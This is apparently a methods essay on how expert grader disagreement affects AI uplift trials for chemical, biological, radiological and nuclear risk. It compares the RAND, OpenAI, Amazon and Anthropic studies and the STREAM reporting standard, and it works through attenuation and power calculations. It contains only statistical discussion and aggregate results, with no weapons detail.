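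A fall in scores would change the raw difference between the arms only if it were larger in one arm. An equal fall on every plan would cancel out, as severity does. Suppose the internet-only plans fell by 0.40 points and the AI-assisted plans by 0.62. The average fall across the 12 teams would be about 0.55 points, which fits the published description, and discussion alone would have created the whole 0.22-point difference. Nothing in the report suggests that this happened. Comparing the average scores in each arm before and after the meeting would show whether it did, and RAND collected the scores needed for this comparison.

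A half-point change could also have altered the order of the plans. The highest viability score in the study, 5.24, went to an extra team whose members were highly experienced with language models. This team finished late, so only two experts from each panel scored its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion. The next-best plan scored 5.11 after discussion. If discussion had lowered the late team's score by the average half point, the team would have come second, but it would still have scored more than a point above the internet-only team in the same scenario, which scored 3.57. The missing discussion therefore barely weakens Mouton and colleagues' conclusion that a team's makeup mattered more than access to a model.

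"General agreement" could also describe quite different levels of reliability. Within the arms, the final viability scores of the 12 main teams had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If the scores before the meeting varied about as much, and two graders on the same panel typically differed by 1.1 points, the reliability of the viability score would be roughly 0.84. If they typically differed by 1.7 points, which could still be called general agreement on a 9-point scale, it would be roughly 0.65.

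Mouton and colleagues do not state whether the graders knew which teams had used a model. All 45 participants came from RAND or the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Two of the eight graders worked at RAND and two had ties to Gryphon, so a grader might have recognized a colleague's work. This matters more when graders discuss plans, because one grader's guess about where a plan came from can influence the rest of the panel.

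### Why agreement after discussion is weak evidence

An agreement coefficient shows how much a score depends on which expert gave it, but only if the experts scored independently. After a discussion, their scores are close partly because they talked, so the coefficient rises even if the scores are no more accurate.

The example trial shows how large this effect can be. Two graders independently score the plans in one arm. The reliability is 0.50 for one grader's scores and 0.67 for the two graders' average. The graders then meet, and each moves halfway toward their joint average on every plan. The averages don't change, so their reliability is still 0.67. But the gaps between the graders are halved, so a one-grader ICC calculated from the revised scores would be about 0.85. If the graders had instead agreed on a single score for each plan, the ICC would be 1.00, but the reliability of that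 score would still be 0.67.

The main argument for the Delphi procedure is that discussion can make scores more accurate. If one biologist notices a fatal error that three others overlooked, the panel's score should fall, but averaging four independent scores would give that error too little weight. The order of speakers at RAND's meeting gave graders a good chance to raise such errors. It may also have lowered scores in general, because graders who argue against a plan usually point to a specific flaw, which the others then find hard to ignore.

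Discussion can also make scores worse. Averaging four independent graders halves the standard deviation of grader error. But if the most confident grader persuades the others every time, the average is no better than one person's opinion, even though the record contains four matching scores.

Researchers can measure agreement and still let graders discuss their scores, as long as they calculate the coefficient from scores submitted before the discussion. RAND's graders submitted scores before they met, so RAND could have calculated a coefficient for each panel. With only 15 plans, the coefficients would have been imprecise, but more informative than a verbal description.

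### OpenAI's second grader

OpenAI's trial had more participants than RAND's but fewer independent opinions on each answer. Its 100 participants were each assigned five tasks, for about 500 answers. A virologist at Gryphon Scientific with more than a decade of threat-assessment experience scored the answers. A second outside expert then confirmed the scores, and an AI grading model also checked them. The human graders did not know which answers came from people who had used GPT-4.

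GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.25 points for students and 0.88 for experts, and raised completeness by 0.41 for students and 0.82 for experts. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. A difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

Having one person score everything rules out differences in severity between graders. Using five tasks also helps, because random errors on separate answers partly offset one another in a participant's total. But adding tasks cannot offset a consistent preference. If this virologist gave more credit than most experts would to the longer, more detailed answers that GPT-4 users tended to write, the extra credit would appear in every task and count as uplift.

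A second expert could reveal such a preference by scoring the answers without knowing the first expert's scores. OpenAI says its second expert confirmed the scores, which suggests that this person had seen them. People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Confirming a score also takes less effort than changing it, since the expert needs a reason to change it.

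Suppose a second grader in the example trial, whose independent scores would have a reliability of 0.50, sees the first score and records a number halfway between it and their own opinion. The one-grader ICC for the recorded scores would be about 0.86, but the reliability of their average would be 0.62, compared with 0.67 for two independent graders. If the second grader accepted every score, the ICC would be 1.00 and the reliability of the average would stay at 0.50. This kind of checking is good at catching slips, such as a skipped rubric item, but it adds little independent judgment to the score.

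Similarly, the AI grading model's agreement with the human scores would be informative if the model had graded independently and OpenAI had published the result. Even then, a grading model built on the same technology as the model under test might favor that model's writing style, and agreement with the human scores would not expose this bias. OpenAI's account does not state how often the second expert or the grading model changed a score, which would have been the simplest available sign of how much the three graders disagreed.

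OpenAI mentions its different scoring rubric as one possible reason its conclusions differed from RAND's. The other possible reasons it gives are its larger sample, its shorter tasks for individuals, and the expert group's access to a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Because the trials differed in all these ways, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of grading.

### Amazon's two panels

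Gupta and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, for Amazon, with 527 participants across four domains. Theirs is also the only one of the three trials described as having several experts score each plan independently and without knowing which arm it came from. Two technical and two operational graders scored every plan. If scores differed by as much as 3 points, or likelihood estimates by as much as 30 percentage points, the researchers added another grader. The final score on each measure was the average of all the graders' scores. They found what they call material uplift only in the radiological domain, mainly in technical scores for plans that participants wrote with the model from the start.

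Mouton and colleagues recommended a similar approach after their own trial, with graders working separately and close attention reserved for large disagreements. Adding a third grader only for large disagreements saves money, but it improves the reliability of the scores just slightly. In the example trial, two graders differ by 3 points or more on 29% of plans, and adding a third grader for those plans raises the reliability of the final scores from 0.67 to 0.69.

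The gain is small because, in the example trial, a large gap between two graders does not indicate that their average is wrong. One may have scored far too high and the other far too low, leaving the average about right. Two graders who agree may both be wrong in the same direction, and the rule does not add a third grader in that case. The rule works better if large gaps come mostly from blunders or from plans that are unusually hard to grade. Gupta and colleagues do not report what share of plans needed an additional grader, which would have given readers a rough measure of agreement.

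The 30-point rule for likelihoods is particularly poor at catching disagreement about plans that nearly everyone considers hopeless. If one grader puts the chance of success at 1% and another at 20%, their estimates differ by a factor of 20, but the 19-point gap is too small to bring in another grader.

Unlike the other trials, the one by Gupta and colleagues reports how both panels answered the same two questions about each plan as a whole: how likely it was to deliver the weapon, and how likely it was to cause mass casualties. The table gives each panel's average for the plans written or revised with the model. The nuclear scenario had no casualty question, and its delivery question concerned material instead of a weapon.

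| Domain | Question | Technical panel | Operational panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Delivery | 11% | 23% |
| Chemical | Mass casualties | 11% | 19% |
| Biological | Delivery | 7% | 25% |
| Biological | Mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% |
| Radiological | Delivery | 23% | 25% |
| Radiological | Mass casualties | 21% | 21% |
| Nuclear | Delivery | 8% | 14% |

The panels nearly agree in the radiological domain but differ widely in the biological one, where the operational panel rated mass casualties more than seven times as likely as the other panel did. Some of this gap may arise because specialists in terrorist tactics miss scientific errors that would lead a biologist to dismiss a plan. But both panels were estimating the probability of the same outcome for the same plans, so at least one was badly wrong on average.

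Because both panels scored every plan, a constant gap between them cancels out of the raw difference, but it affects any conclusion based on the level of the scores. Gupta and colleagues also tested whether assisted plans were reliable enough to cause concern, by comparing the lower of the two panel averages with a threshold based on historical cases. The threshold for mass casualties in the biological domain was 4%. The technical panel's average was below it and the operational panel's was far above it, so the result depended on which panel was used. The average of the two panels, about 11%, would have exceeded the threshold.

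The panels' average radiological ratings match, but the panels disagreed about which plans to rate higher. The technical panel rated delivery more likely for plans written with the model from the start (28%) than for plans revised with it (17%). The operational panel rated delivery more likely for the revised plans (28%) than for those written with the model from the start (21%). The panels disagreed in the same way on mass casualties.

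A grader-by-condition difference produces this pattern, although here the graders are two panels and the conditions are two ways of using the model, not assisted and unassisted work. The averages come from 35 plans written with the model and 43 revised plans, and chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, the reversal shows that two groups of blinded experts can agree closely on the overall level of the scores but disagree about which group of participants did better. That disagreement would probably not show up in a single agreement figure for the whole study.

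How well two graders on the same panel agreed is still unknown. Gupta and colleagues employed 67 experts and had at least two independent scores on every measure for every plan, which is enough data to estimate agreement within each panel, domain and arm. No other trial in this group could have estimated grader agreement so precisely.

### Anthropic's uplift ratios

Anthropic's trials are much smaller. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary of earlier studies, a 2024 trial with 30 people in three arms found no significant uplift. A 2025 trial had 8 to 10 people in each group and gave uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans in the 2025 trial.

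These headline results are ratios, so grader severity does not cancel out of them. Suppose the control group averaged 25 points out of 100 and the Opus 4 group 63.25, which gives the ratio of 2.53. The ratio would have been about 2.3 if the graders had been 5 points more lenient with everyone, and about 2.9 if they had been 5 points harsher.

A consistency ICC would not show a shift of that kind. An absolute-agreement ICC would not show it either if all the graders shared the same standards, as colleagues trained together at one firm might. Reporting the raw difference and both group means alongside the ratio avoids most of this problem.

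With groups of 8 to 10, differences between participants would leave a great deal of uncertainty even if the grading were perfect. Small groups also make any estimate of agreement imprecise. Three arms of that size yield fewer than 30 plans, and an ICC calculated within one arm is based on at most 10.

### The three larger trials compared

| Trial | Participants | Who scored each plan or answer | Blinded | When graders differed | What it reports on agreement |
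|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 45, in 15 teams | Four biology and four security experts | Not stated | They discussed and rescored | "General agreement" at first |
| OpenAI | 100 | One expert, with a second confirming | Yes | Not stated | No coefficient in the text |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Two technical and two operational experts | Yes | An additional expert scored the plan | No coefficient in the text, but separate panel averages |

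The trial with the fewest plans had the most graders per plan, which partly makes up for its small size. OpenAI's trial had close to one independent opinion per answer, so its scores depend more than the other trials' do on the reliability of a single expert, which none of the trials reports.

### Trials that do not depend on graders

Some uplift studies avoid grader disagreement by using answer keys or physical measurements. Gupta and colleagues' summary of the 2026 study of novices on computer-based biology tasks reports a sample of 57 and an accuracy uplift ratio of 4.16. A combined analysis of the tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial estimated an uplift ratio of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

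That interval is wide even though the outcome depended little on expert opinion, so better grading alone would not make a trial precise. Even without graders, researchers need enough participants, and tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy.

Answer keys also involve judgment, but at an earlier stage, when someone writes the questions and decides what counts as correct. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows how much this can matter. OpenAI's o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer per question. When the test's designers required them to identify every correct answer, on a slightly different set of questions, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Only the second version showed a difference between the models, although graders did not disagree in either.

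Anyone can see the rule in an answer key and apply it again to the same responses. A reader who doubts an expert's score of 6 out of 10 can check it only if a second expert also scored the work.

### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM is a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. One of the 28 criteria in version 1 concerns agreement between human graders. For partial credit, a developer must say something about how well the graders agreed. For full credit, it must give a suitable statistic, such as Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or a Spearman correlation, or explain why none is suitable and describe the disagreements. A separate criterion covers whether the graders were blinded, how many independently scored each item and how the developer settled their differences.

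By this measure, RAND's remark about general agreement would earn partial credit. OpenAI and Gupta and colleagues describe some parts of their grading procedures in more detail than RAND does, but neither says how well their graders agreed overall.

The criterion is a sensible minimum, but readers could still learn little about ρ from a study that meets it. It does not require developers to state which version of alpha they used or whether the figure describes one grader or an average. A Spearman correlation compares only how two graders rank the work, so it ignores differences in how severely they score. The criterion also does not require developers to calculate agreement before graders discuss their scores. In the standard's sample wording for the grading process, three graders discuss every question on which their scores differ, and the developer excludes the 7% of responses on which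 they cannot reach consensus. A coefficient calculated after such exclusions would be too high.

Excluding disputed work would do more damage in an uplift study. If graders disagree more often about AI-assisted plans, the treatment arm loses more of its plans, and random assignment no longer makes the two arms comparable. Averaging the disputed scores, as Gupta and colleagues did, keeps every participant in the analysis.

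STREAM's first version formally covers only benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions, and it warns that meeting its criteria is not enough for a trial with human participants. An appendix offers preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It covers task design, the choice of participants, the treatment and control groups, and participants' skill with AI, and it refers researchers to reporting standards for clinical trials. Grader agreement is not among its main topics, although graders probably matter more in a trial that scores written plans than in most benchmarks.

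Reed and colleagues used version 1 of the standard, the latest available when they wrote, to assess three model reports from spring 2025. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This assessment also left out uplift studies. It compared 23 criteria across individual benchmarks and reports. At least one report met 16 of the criteria in part or in full, and no report met the other seven. Reed and colleagues chose these companies because their reporting was comparatively detailed, so the results probably overstate the quality of reporting across the industry.

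Reed and colleagues' own method also shows that a detailed checklist leaves room for disagreement. For most benchmarks, two analysts separately judged whether a report met each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then discussed the differences and settled a few by majority vote. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that this unavoidably required some subjective judgment, even though the questions were about what a document contained. Graders have a harder task when they must estimate whether a plan would succeed.

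### Agreement in comparable expert grading

Without agreement coefficients from the uplift trials, the best guide is how well experts agree on similar work. Psychiatrists who judged mental health chatbots' responses had single-grader ICCs below 0.40. They shared a profession and were judging short texts on matters they deal with every day, which suggests that expertise alone does not produce close agreement.

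In a 2026 field experiment with blinded graders, agreement was 0.56 by ICC, 0.46 by alpha and 0.21 by weighted kappa. On the usual verbal scales, the ICC would count as moderate and the kappa as fair, although both measure agreement in the same grading.

The figures given earlier for journal peer review (0.34) and for single clinicians in Kim and colleagues' biomarker study (0.36 to 0.63) are similar. A reliability of about 0.35 to 0.55 is therefore a reasonable working assumption for one expert scoring one plan. The example trial's 0.50 is toward the upper end of that range.

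The number of independent graders then makes a considerable difference:

| Independent graders per score | If one grader's reliability is 0.35 | If one grader's reliability is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

The first row is the closest match for a single answer in OpenAI's trial, the second for a technical score in Gupta and colleagues' trial, and the third for one panel's scores in RAND's trial before discussion. These figures assume that graders work independently and that differences in how strictly they grade either cancel out or already count as error in the one-grader figure.

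They also assume that plans in uplift studies differ in quality about as much as the material in the other fields, which may be too optimistic. None of the plans in RAND's trial reached the part of the scale labeled satisfactory, and reliability is lower when plans are uniformly weak. A detailed rubric, however, raises reliability. OpenAI's point-by-point rubric left the grader less to decide than a request for an overall estimate of success, so its scores may have been more reliable than the table implies.

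## How grader error shrinks the standardized effect

If one expert's scores have a reliability between 0.35 and 0.55, a trial with one grader per plan will typically report a standardized effect (*d*) only 59% to 74% as large as the true one. Statisticians call this attenuation. It lowers *d* but not the raw difference in points, because *d* is that difference divided by the spread of the scores, which grader error widens.

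### The attenuation formula

Because reliability is the true share of the variance within an arm, the standard deviation of the scores is the true standard deviation divided by √ρ. Random error leaves the expected raw difference unchanged, so dividing it by this larger standard deviation gives

observed *d* = true *d* × √ρ

In the example trial with one grader, the raw difference stays at 1.6 points, but the standard deviation rises from 2.0 to 2.83, so *d* falls from 0.80 to 0.57 (1.6 ÷ 2.83).

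| Reliability of the scores | √ρ | Observed *d* when the true *d* is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The standardized effect is multiplied by the square root of reliability, so it shrinks less than reliability does, and raising reliability matters most when reliability is low. *A standard for test reliability in group research* concludes that raising reliability beyond 0.80 has only a limited effect on results.

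Differences in grader severity shrink *d* further when different graders score different plans. If severities in the example trial had a standard deviation of 1 point and each plan went to a different randomly chosen grader, the variance of the scores would be 9 instead of 8, and *d* would fall to 0.53.

Recruiting more participants does not correct this shrinkage. With 20,000 participants in each arm, the example trial would estimate *d* very precisely, but the estimate would settle at 0.57. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes that, for correlations too, adding observations does not reduce the gap between the observed value and the true one.

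### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the original formula, for correlations, in 1904. Earlier researchers had found almost no relationship between simple mental tests and ratings of intelligence. Spearman argued that these low correlations reflected the quality of the measurements more than the underlying relationship (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*). In his formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. In a trial, one of the two variables is the arm, which researchers know without error, so only unreliability in the scores shrinks the effect.

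In *Distribution Theory for Glass's Estimator of Effect Size and Related Estimators*, Hedges (1981) derived how measurement error shrinks *d*. His worked example was a learning-skills program in 33 third-grade classes, with each class's average test score as the outcome. Those averages had a reliability above 0.99, so the shrinkage was negligible. A single expert's opinion of a written plan is much less reliable, so it would shrink *d* more.

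John Hunter and Frank Schmidt brought the correction into meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from many studies. According to the teaching page *Meta-analysis and effect size*, they divided each effect size by the square root of the outcome's reliability.

When a study compares separate groups, measurement error shrinks *d* but not the raw difference, because *d* depends on the spread between people's scores and error adds to that spread. Some researchers still believe that reliability matters only for comparisons between individuals. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) quotes several papers that make this mistake and traces it to experiments in which the same people do a task under two conditions. If nearly everyone in such an experiment changes by the same amount, the effect is strong even though the task hardly distinguishes one person from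 another.

### Do grader errors average zero?

The formula assumes that errors average zero, are unrelated to true scores and are equally large in both arms. The textbook chapter *Classical Measurement Errors* points out that errors average zero by definition if the true score is the expected result of the measurement. If the true score is instead some real property of the thing measured, researchers have to assume that errors average zero.

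For plans, the first definition applies, so errors average zero across the whole pool of graders. They may not average zero across the two or three graders a trial recruits, or when readers treat the scores as measuring whether a plan would work.

Hedges analyzed this second problem as a lack of validity, meaning that the scores partly measure something other than the intended quality. Poor validity always lowers *d* if the treatment affects only the intended quality. But *d* can be too low or too high if the treatment also affects the irrelevant part of the score, as AI assistance may do by making plans more fluent.

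Suppose all graders in the pool give AI-assisted plans in the example trial an extra 0.66 points for fluent prose. The raw difference rises from 1.6 to 2.26, and one grader's scores give a *d* of 0.80. This matches the true effect on the plans' soundness, but only because the bias and the attenuation happen to cancel out. A researcher who then corrected for attenuation would get 1.13, which is too high.

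### Are errors equally large in both arms?

Graders may find long AI-assisted plans harder to score consistently than short ones. Suppose the standard deviation of grader error in the example trial were 1.5 points in the control arm and 2.5 in the treatment arm. The reliabilities would be 0.64 and 0.39. For arms with the same true spread, Karvelis and Diaconescu give this formula, in which ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two reliabilities:

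observed *d* = true *d* × √(2ρ₁ρ₂ ÷ (ρ₁ + ρ₂))

The result is 0.56, almost the same as the 0.57 with equal errors. Unequal error therefore barely changes the observed *d*, but estimating the true *d* from only one arm's reliability can give a misleading result. Correcting with the control arm's reliability would give 0.70, and correcting with the treatment arm's would give 0.89.

A difference between the arms in the spread of true scores is more troublesome. If everyone in the treatment arm follows similar advice from the model, the true scores there might have a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 2.0. The average benefit would still be 1.6 points, but the true *d* would rise from 0.80 to 1.01 because the two arms' combined standard deviation would be smaller. Gene Glass, who developed an early version of the standardized effect, divided by the control arm's standard deviation alone, which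 would keep the effect at 0.80. The standardized mean difference has no single definition, as the blog post *Cohen's d_z makes me dizzy when considering measurement error* (2023) observes, so a study needs to state which standard deviation it used. Readers can avoid the problem by looking at the raw difference.

### Floor effects on means and ratios

Grading errors depend on a plan's quality when the scale has a lowest score, because a grader who misjudges a worthless plan can only score it too high. If uplift studies recruit novices for a hard task, many of the novices' plans may be near the bottom of the scale.

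The true score is an average over unlimited graders, so it already includes the upward bias, and comparing recorded scores with it would hide the problem. A clearer comparison is with the correct score, which a grader who applied the rubric without mistakes would give. Suppose graders' impressions differ from the correct score with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the example trial, and graders record any impression below 0 as 0.

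| Correct score | Average recorded score | Upward push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 0.02 |

Suppose that half the control plans deserve a 0 and half a 2, while half the treatment plans deserve a 1 and half a 4. The correct means are 1.0 and 2.5, but the recorded means are about 1.5 and 2.7 because the scale's floor raises the control mean more. Random misjudgments therefore bias the raw difference, which was supposed to be unaffected, from 1.5 points down to 1.2.

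The uplift ratio falls more, from 2.5 to 1.8, because the floor inflates the control mean most, and the control mean is the ratio's denominator. Even if the floor had raised both means by half a point, leaving the raw difference intact, the ratio would have dropped to 2.0. Ratios such as those Anthropic reports are therefore most sensitive to such a floor when the control group scores low, which is also when the ratios tend to be largest.

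Estimates of a plan's chance of success also cannot fall below zero. In Gupta and colleagues' trial, the technical panel put the average chance of mass casualties from assisted biological plans at 2.6%. If one in twenty plans had no chance of success but graders gave each of those a 20% chance, that error alone would add one percentage point to such an average.

A floor's effect on *d* is harder to predict, because the floor narrows both the spread of the scores and the gap between the arms. It also makes errors smaller for weak plans than for average ones, so the arms no longer have equal error. Karvelis and Diaconescu warn that their formulas may be imprecise when data are far from a bell curve.

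The example trial's means are near the middle of the scale, so recording scores below 0 as 0 and scores above 10 as 10 would reduce the expected raw difference only from 1.6 to about 1.5 points. Researchers can check for a larger reduction by counting how many plans in each arm received the lowest score. A pilot study can also show whether the rubric separates weak plans from worthless ones.

### Correcting for attenuation

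Researchers who know the reliability can reverse the formula:

corrected *d* = observed *d* ÷ √ρ

In the example trial, 0.57 ÷ √0.5 gives the true value of 0.80. Some studies report only the reliability for both arms combined, which the treatment effect inflates. For these studies, *Classical Measurement Errors* describes a correction that converts *d* to a correlation between arm and score, divides that by the square root of the combined reliability, and converts the result back to *d*. The combined reliability in the example trial is 0.54, and this method also gives 0.80.

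The correction makes the estimate larger but adds no power, because it increases *d* and its standard error by the same factor. It divides *d* by √ρ, and Hedges shows that it divides the variance of the estimate by ρ, which means the standard error is also divided by √ρ. With 20 people per arm, the observed *d* of 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.32, and the corrected *d* of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.46. Both estimates are about 1.75 standard errors from zero.

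Correcting for grader error widens the 95% confidence interval for *d* from −0.07 to 1.20 before correction to −0.09 to 1.69 after it. If graders had made no errors, a trial that found a *d* of 0.80 would have had an interval of about 0.15 to 1.45. Adjusting the estimate afterward cannot narrow the interval as better grading would have.

Hedges found that *d* is slightly too large on average in small samples, because the standard deviation is estimated imprecisely. A separate correction removes this bias, which is about 2% with 20 people per arm and about 4% with 10. Both are much smaller than the 29% reduction from attenuation in the example trial.

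### Uncertainty about the reliability

The calculation so far treats the reliability as known, but researchers have to estimate it. Suppose two graders score all 40 plans and the estimated one-grader reliability is 0.50, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.70. If the observed *d* of 0.57 comes from one grader's scores, the corrected value could be from 0.68 to about 1.2, even before counting the sampling error in *d*.

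Averaging the two graders' scores makes the correction smaller and therefore less sensitive to this uncertainty. The observed *d* would then be 0.65, and the same interval for the one-grader reliability would put the corrected value between 0.72 and 1.07.

In a trial this small, however, chance differences between participants matter far more than uncertainty about the reliability. *Classical Measurement Errors* gives an approximate formula that combines both sources of error, treating *d* and the reliability as estimates from separate samples. In the example trial, including the uncertainty about the reliability raises the standard error of the corrected *d* only from 0.46 to 0.47.

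Uncertainty about the reliability matters more in a large trial that double-grades only a few plans. With 500 people per arm and a reliability estimated from 40 plans, the standard error would be 0.09 if researchers treated the reliability as known, but 0.13 if they included its uncertainty.

Ignoring uncertainty in the reliability estimates can make confidence intervals for corrected correlations miss the true value far too often. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) proposed a deliberately conservative interval because the methods then in use performed poorly in small samples. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) tested the usual 95% interval, which treats reliabilities as exact. In simulations with a reliability of 0.60, a true correlation of 0.90, and more extreme values than a bell curve would produce, that interval contained the true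 value only 52% to 82% of the time. An interval that allowed for uncertain reliabilities contained it 87% to 92% of the time.

### When to correct

The best reason to correct an effect size for grader error is to compare studies with different grading. Two trials of the same model might have similar participants and the same true *d* of 0.80. If one uses a single grader with a reliability of 0.35, its observed *d* would be about 0.47. If the other averages four graders, each with a reliability of 0.55, its observed *d* would be about 0.73. A reader might conclude that the model helped the second group about 55% more, although the gap comes only from the reliability of the grading.

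Hunter and Schmidt (2000) make this argument about meta-analysis in general. Studies with more measurement error tend to find smaller standardized effects, so results will vary between studies even if the true effect is the same. *Obtaining Unbiased Results in Meta-Analysis* adds that ignoring this error can distort conclusions about both the average effect and how much effects differ between studies. Comparing raw score differences would avoid the problem if trials shared a scale, but uplift studies have used scales of 9, 10, 11 and 96 points.

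One argument against correction is that the reliability is often a guess. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* criticizes a well-known series of meta-analyses that had reliability information for only some studies. Schmidt and Hunter settled on 0.60 for measures of job performance, but other specialists were skeptical of that figure. Dividing by √0.60 raises every effect by 29%. If the actual reliability was 0.80, the increase should have been 12%.

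The largest uplift studies report no agreement coefficient. If their coefficients fell between 0.35 and 0.55, the range for other kinds of expert grading, an observed *d* of 0.57 would correct to between 0.76 and 0.96. Reporting a single corrected value from that range would overstate the precision of the data.

Even a published reliability coefficient may be the wrong one for the correction. In the example trial, averaging two graders' scores gives a *d* of 0.65 and a reliability of 0.67. Correcting with the one-grader reliability of 0.50 would raise *d* too far, to 0.92. A coefficient inflated by discussion, as in the earlier example of graders who moved halfway toward their average, would raise it only to 0.68, which is too low. Researchers sometimes notice that they have overcorrected a correlation because the result is above 1, which is impossible, but *d* has no upper limit that would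 expose the same mistake.

Correcting for grader error also magnifies any other error in the estimate, including a chance overestimate from a small trial. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats warnings from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky that corrected correlations are unsuited to significance tests, cannot be compared directly with uncorrected ones, and do not make up for imprecise measurement. These warnings also apply to a corrected *d*.

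The sensible compromise is to report the raw difference and the uncorrected *d* as the main results, and corrected values for a range of plausible reliabilities as a check. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* describes a similar approach for a large international survey of well-being. The survey's researchers generally cannot estimate reliability from their data, so they use Spearman's correction only to test how sensitive their conclusions are to measurement error.

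### Estimating grader effects directly

Researchers who have every individual score can use a mixed model instead of correcting a summary figure. A mixed model is a regression that estimates the average difference between the arms and how much variation comes from each source. In an uplift study, the sources would be participants, grader severity, grader-by-condition differences and the remaining error. Moss similarly recommends modeling the underlying quantities rather than correcting correlations when raw data are available.

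In the simplest case, where every grader scores every plan, both methods give the same answer. The model's raw difference equals the difference between the arms' average scores, and dividing it by the estimated standard deviation of true scores gives the corrected *d*. In the example trial, this is 1.6 ÷ 2.0, or 0.80. The model is no better than the other method at removing the uncertainty from having only 40 participants.

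When harsh graders receive more plans from one arm, the raw difference between arms is biased, and correcting for attenuation cannot fix it. A model that estimates each grader's severity can remove this bias, as long as the graders score enough plans from both arms. Researchers can also let the model's error differ between arms, or treat a recorded 0 as "0 or lower" to allow for a floor, although the floor adjustment relies heavily on the assumed distribution of the scores.

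The model can estimate reliability only if at least some plans have two independent scores. With one score per plan, a low score could come from a poor plan or a harsh misjudgment, and the model cannot separate the two.

Estimating how much graders differ in the gap they see between the arms takes more than a few graders. With two graders, the estimate rests on a single comparison. Even if random error were negligible, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of those gaps would run from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With 12 graders, about as many as Gupta and colleagues had on each technical panel, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate.

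## How grader error reduces statistical power

Grader error makes a trial less likely to detect a real effect, and correcting the standardized effect afterward does not help. In the example trial, replacing perfect grading with one grader cuts power from about 69% to 41%. Recruiting about twice as many people would restore the lost power.

### From error variance to power

A t-test, the usual test for a difference between two means, divides the raw difference by its standard error. With *n* people in each arm,

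standard error = √(2 × (true variance + error variance) ÷ *n*)

In the example trial, one grader raises the standard error from 0.63 points to √(2 × (4 + 4)/20), or 0.89 points.

With 40 participants, a difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 2.02 standard errors from zero. This threshold is 1.28 points with perfect grading and 1.81 points with one grader. The true difference is 1.6 points, so a trial with one grader gives a significant result only if chance raises the measured difference at least 0.21 points above the true one, which happens about 41% of the time.

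If each plan went to a different randomly chosen grader and grader severity had a standard deviation of 1 point, power would fall further, to about 38%.

Grader error removes a larger share of a trial's power when the significance test is stricter. Researchers who test ten outcomes often divide the significance level by ten, so that the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5%. At that stricter level, power in the example trial falls from about 34% with perfect grading to 13% with one grader. To reach significance, the one-grader trial would need a measured difference of 2.67 points, a full point more than the true difference.

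### Why sample size depends on 1/ρ

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, the level for which Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, tabulated sample sizes. In the standard formula, which Karvelis and Diaconescu use, the number needed in each arm is

participants per arm ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (observed *d*)² = 15.7 ÷ (observed *d*)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Grader error multiplies *d* by √ρ, so it multiplies *d*² by ρ:

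participants per arm ≈ 15.7 ÷ (ρ × (true *d*)²)

The number of participants needed is therefore proportional to 1/ρ. For the example trial, the formula gives 24.5 people per arm with perfect grading and 49 with one grader. A t-test needs about one more person per arm because it estimates the spread of the scores from the sample, so the trial needs about 26 and 50 people per arm, respectively.

| Reliability | Power with 20 per arm | Participants per arm for 80% power |
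|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 31% | 71 |
| 0.50 | 41% | 50 |
| 0.55 | 45% | 46 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 32 |
| 1.00 | 69% | 26 |

Small effects already require larger samples, so the same multiplier adds more people. If the true *d* were 0.4, using one grader would raise the requirement from about 99 people per arm to 197.

The rule starts from the true *d*, but researchers usually plan with effects from earlier studies, which grader error has already shrunk. Dividing by ρ again would count the same error twice, so they need to adjust only for the difference in reliability between the old grading and the new. Suppose earlier trials with a reliability of 0.80 found a *d* of 0.40, and a new trial will use one grader with a reliability of 0.50. The expected *d* in the new trial is 0.40 × √(0.50/0.80), or 0.32, which requires about 158 people per arm instead of 99.

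Adding participants compensates only for random error. *Measurement Error in Continuous Endpoints in Randomised Trials* (2018) warns that systematic error or error that differs between arms can substantially bias the estimated effect. It recommends correcting this bias with a calibration sample, a separate group whose outcomes researchers measure both with and without error. Nobody can measure a plan's quality without error, but a large panel could score a few plans from each arm to show whether the trial's graders were biased.

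### Sample sizes in clinical trials

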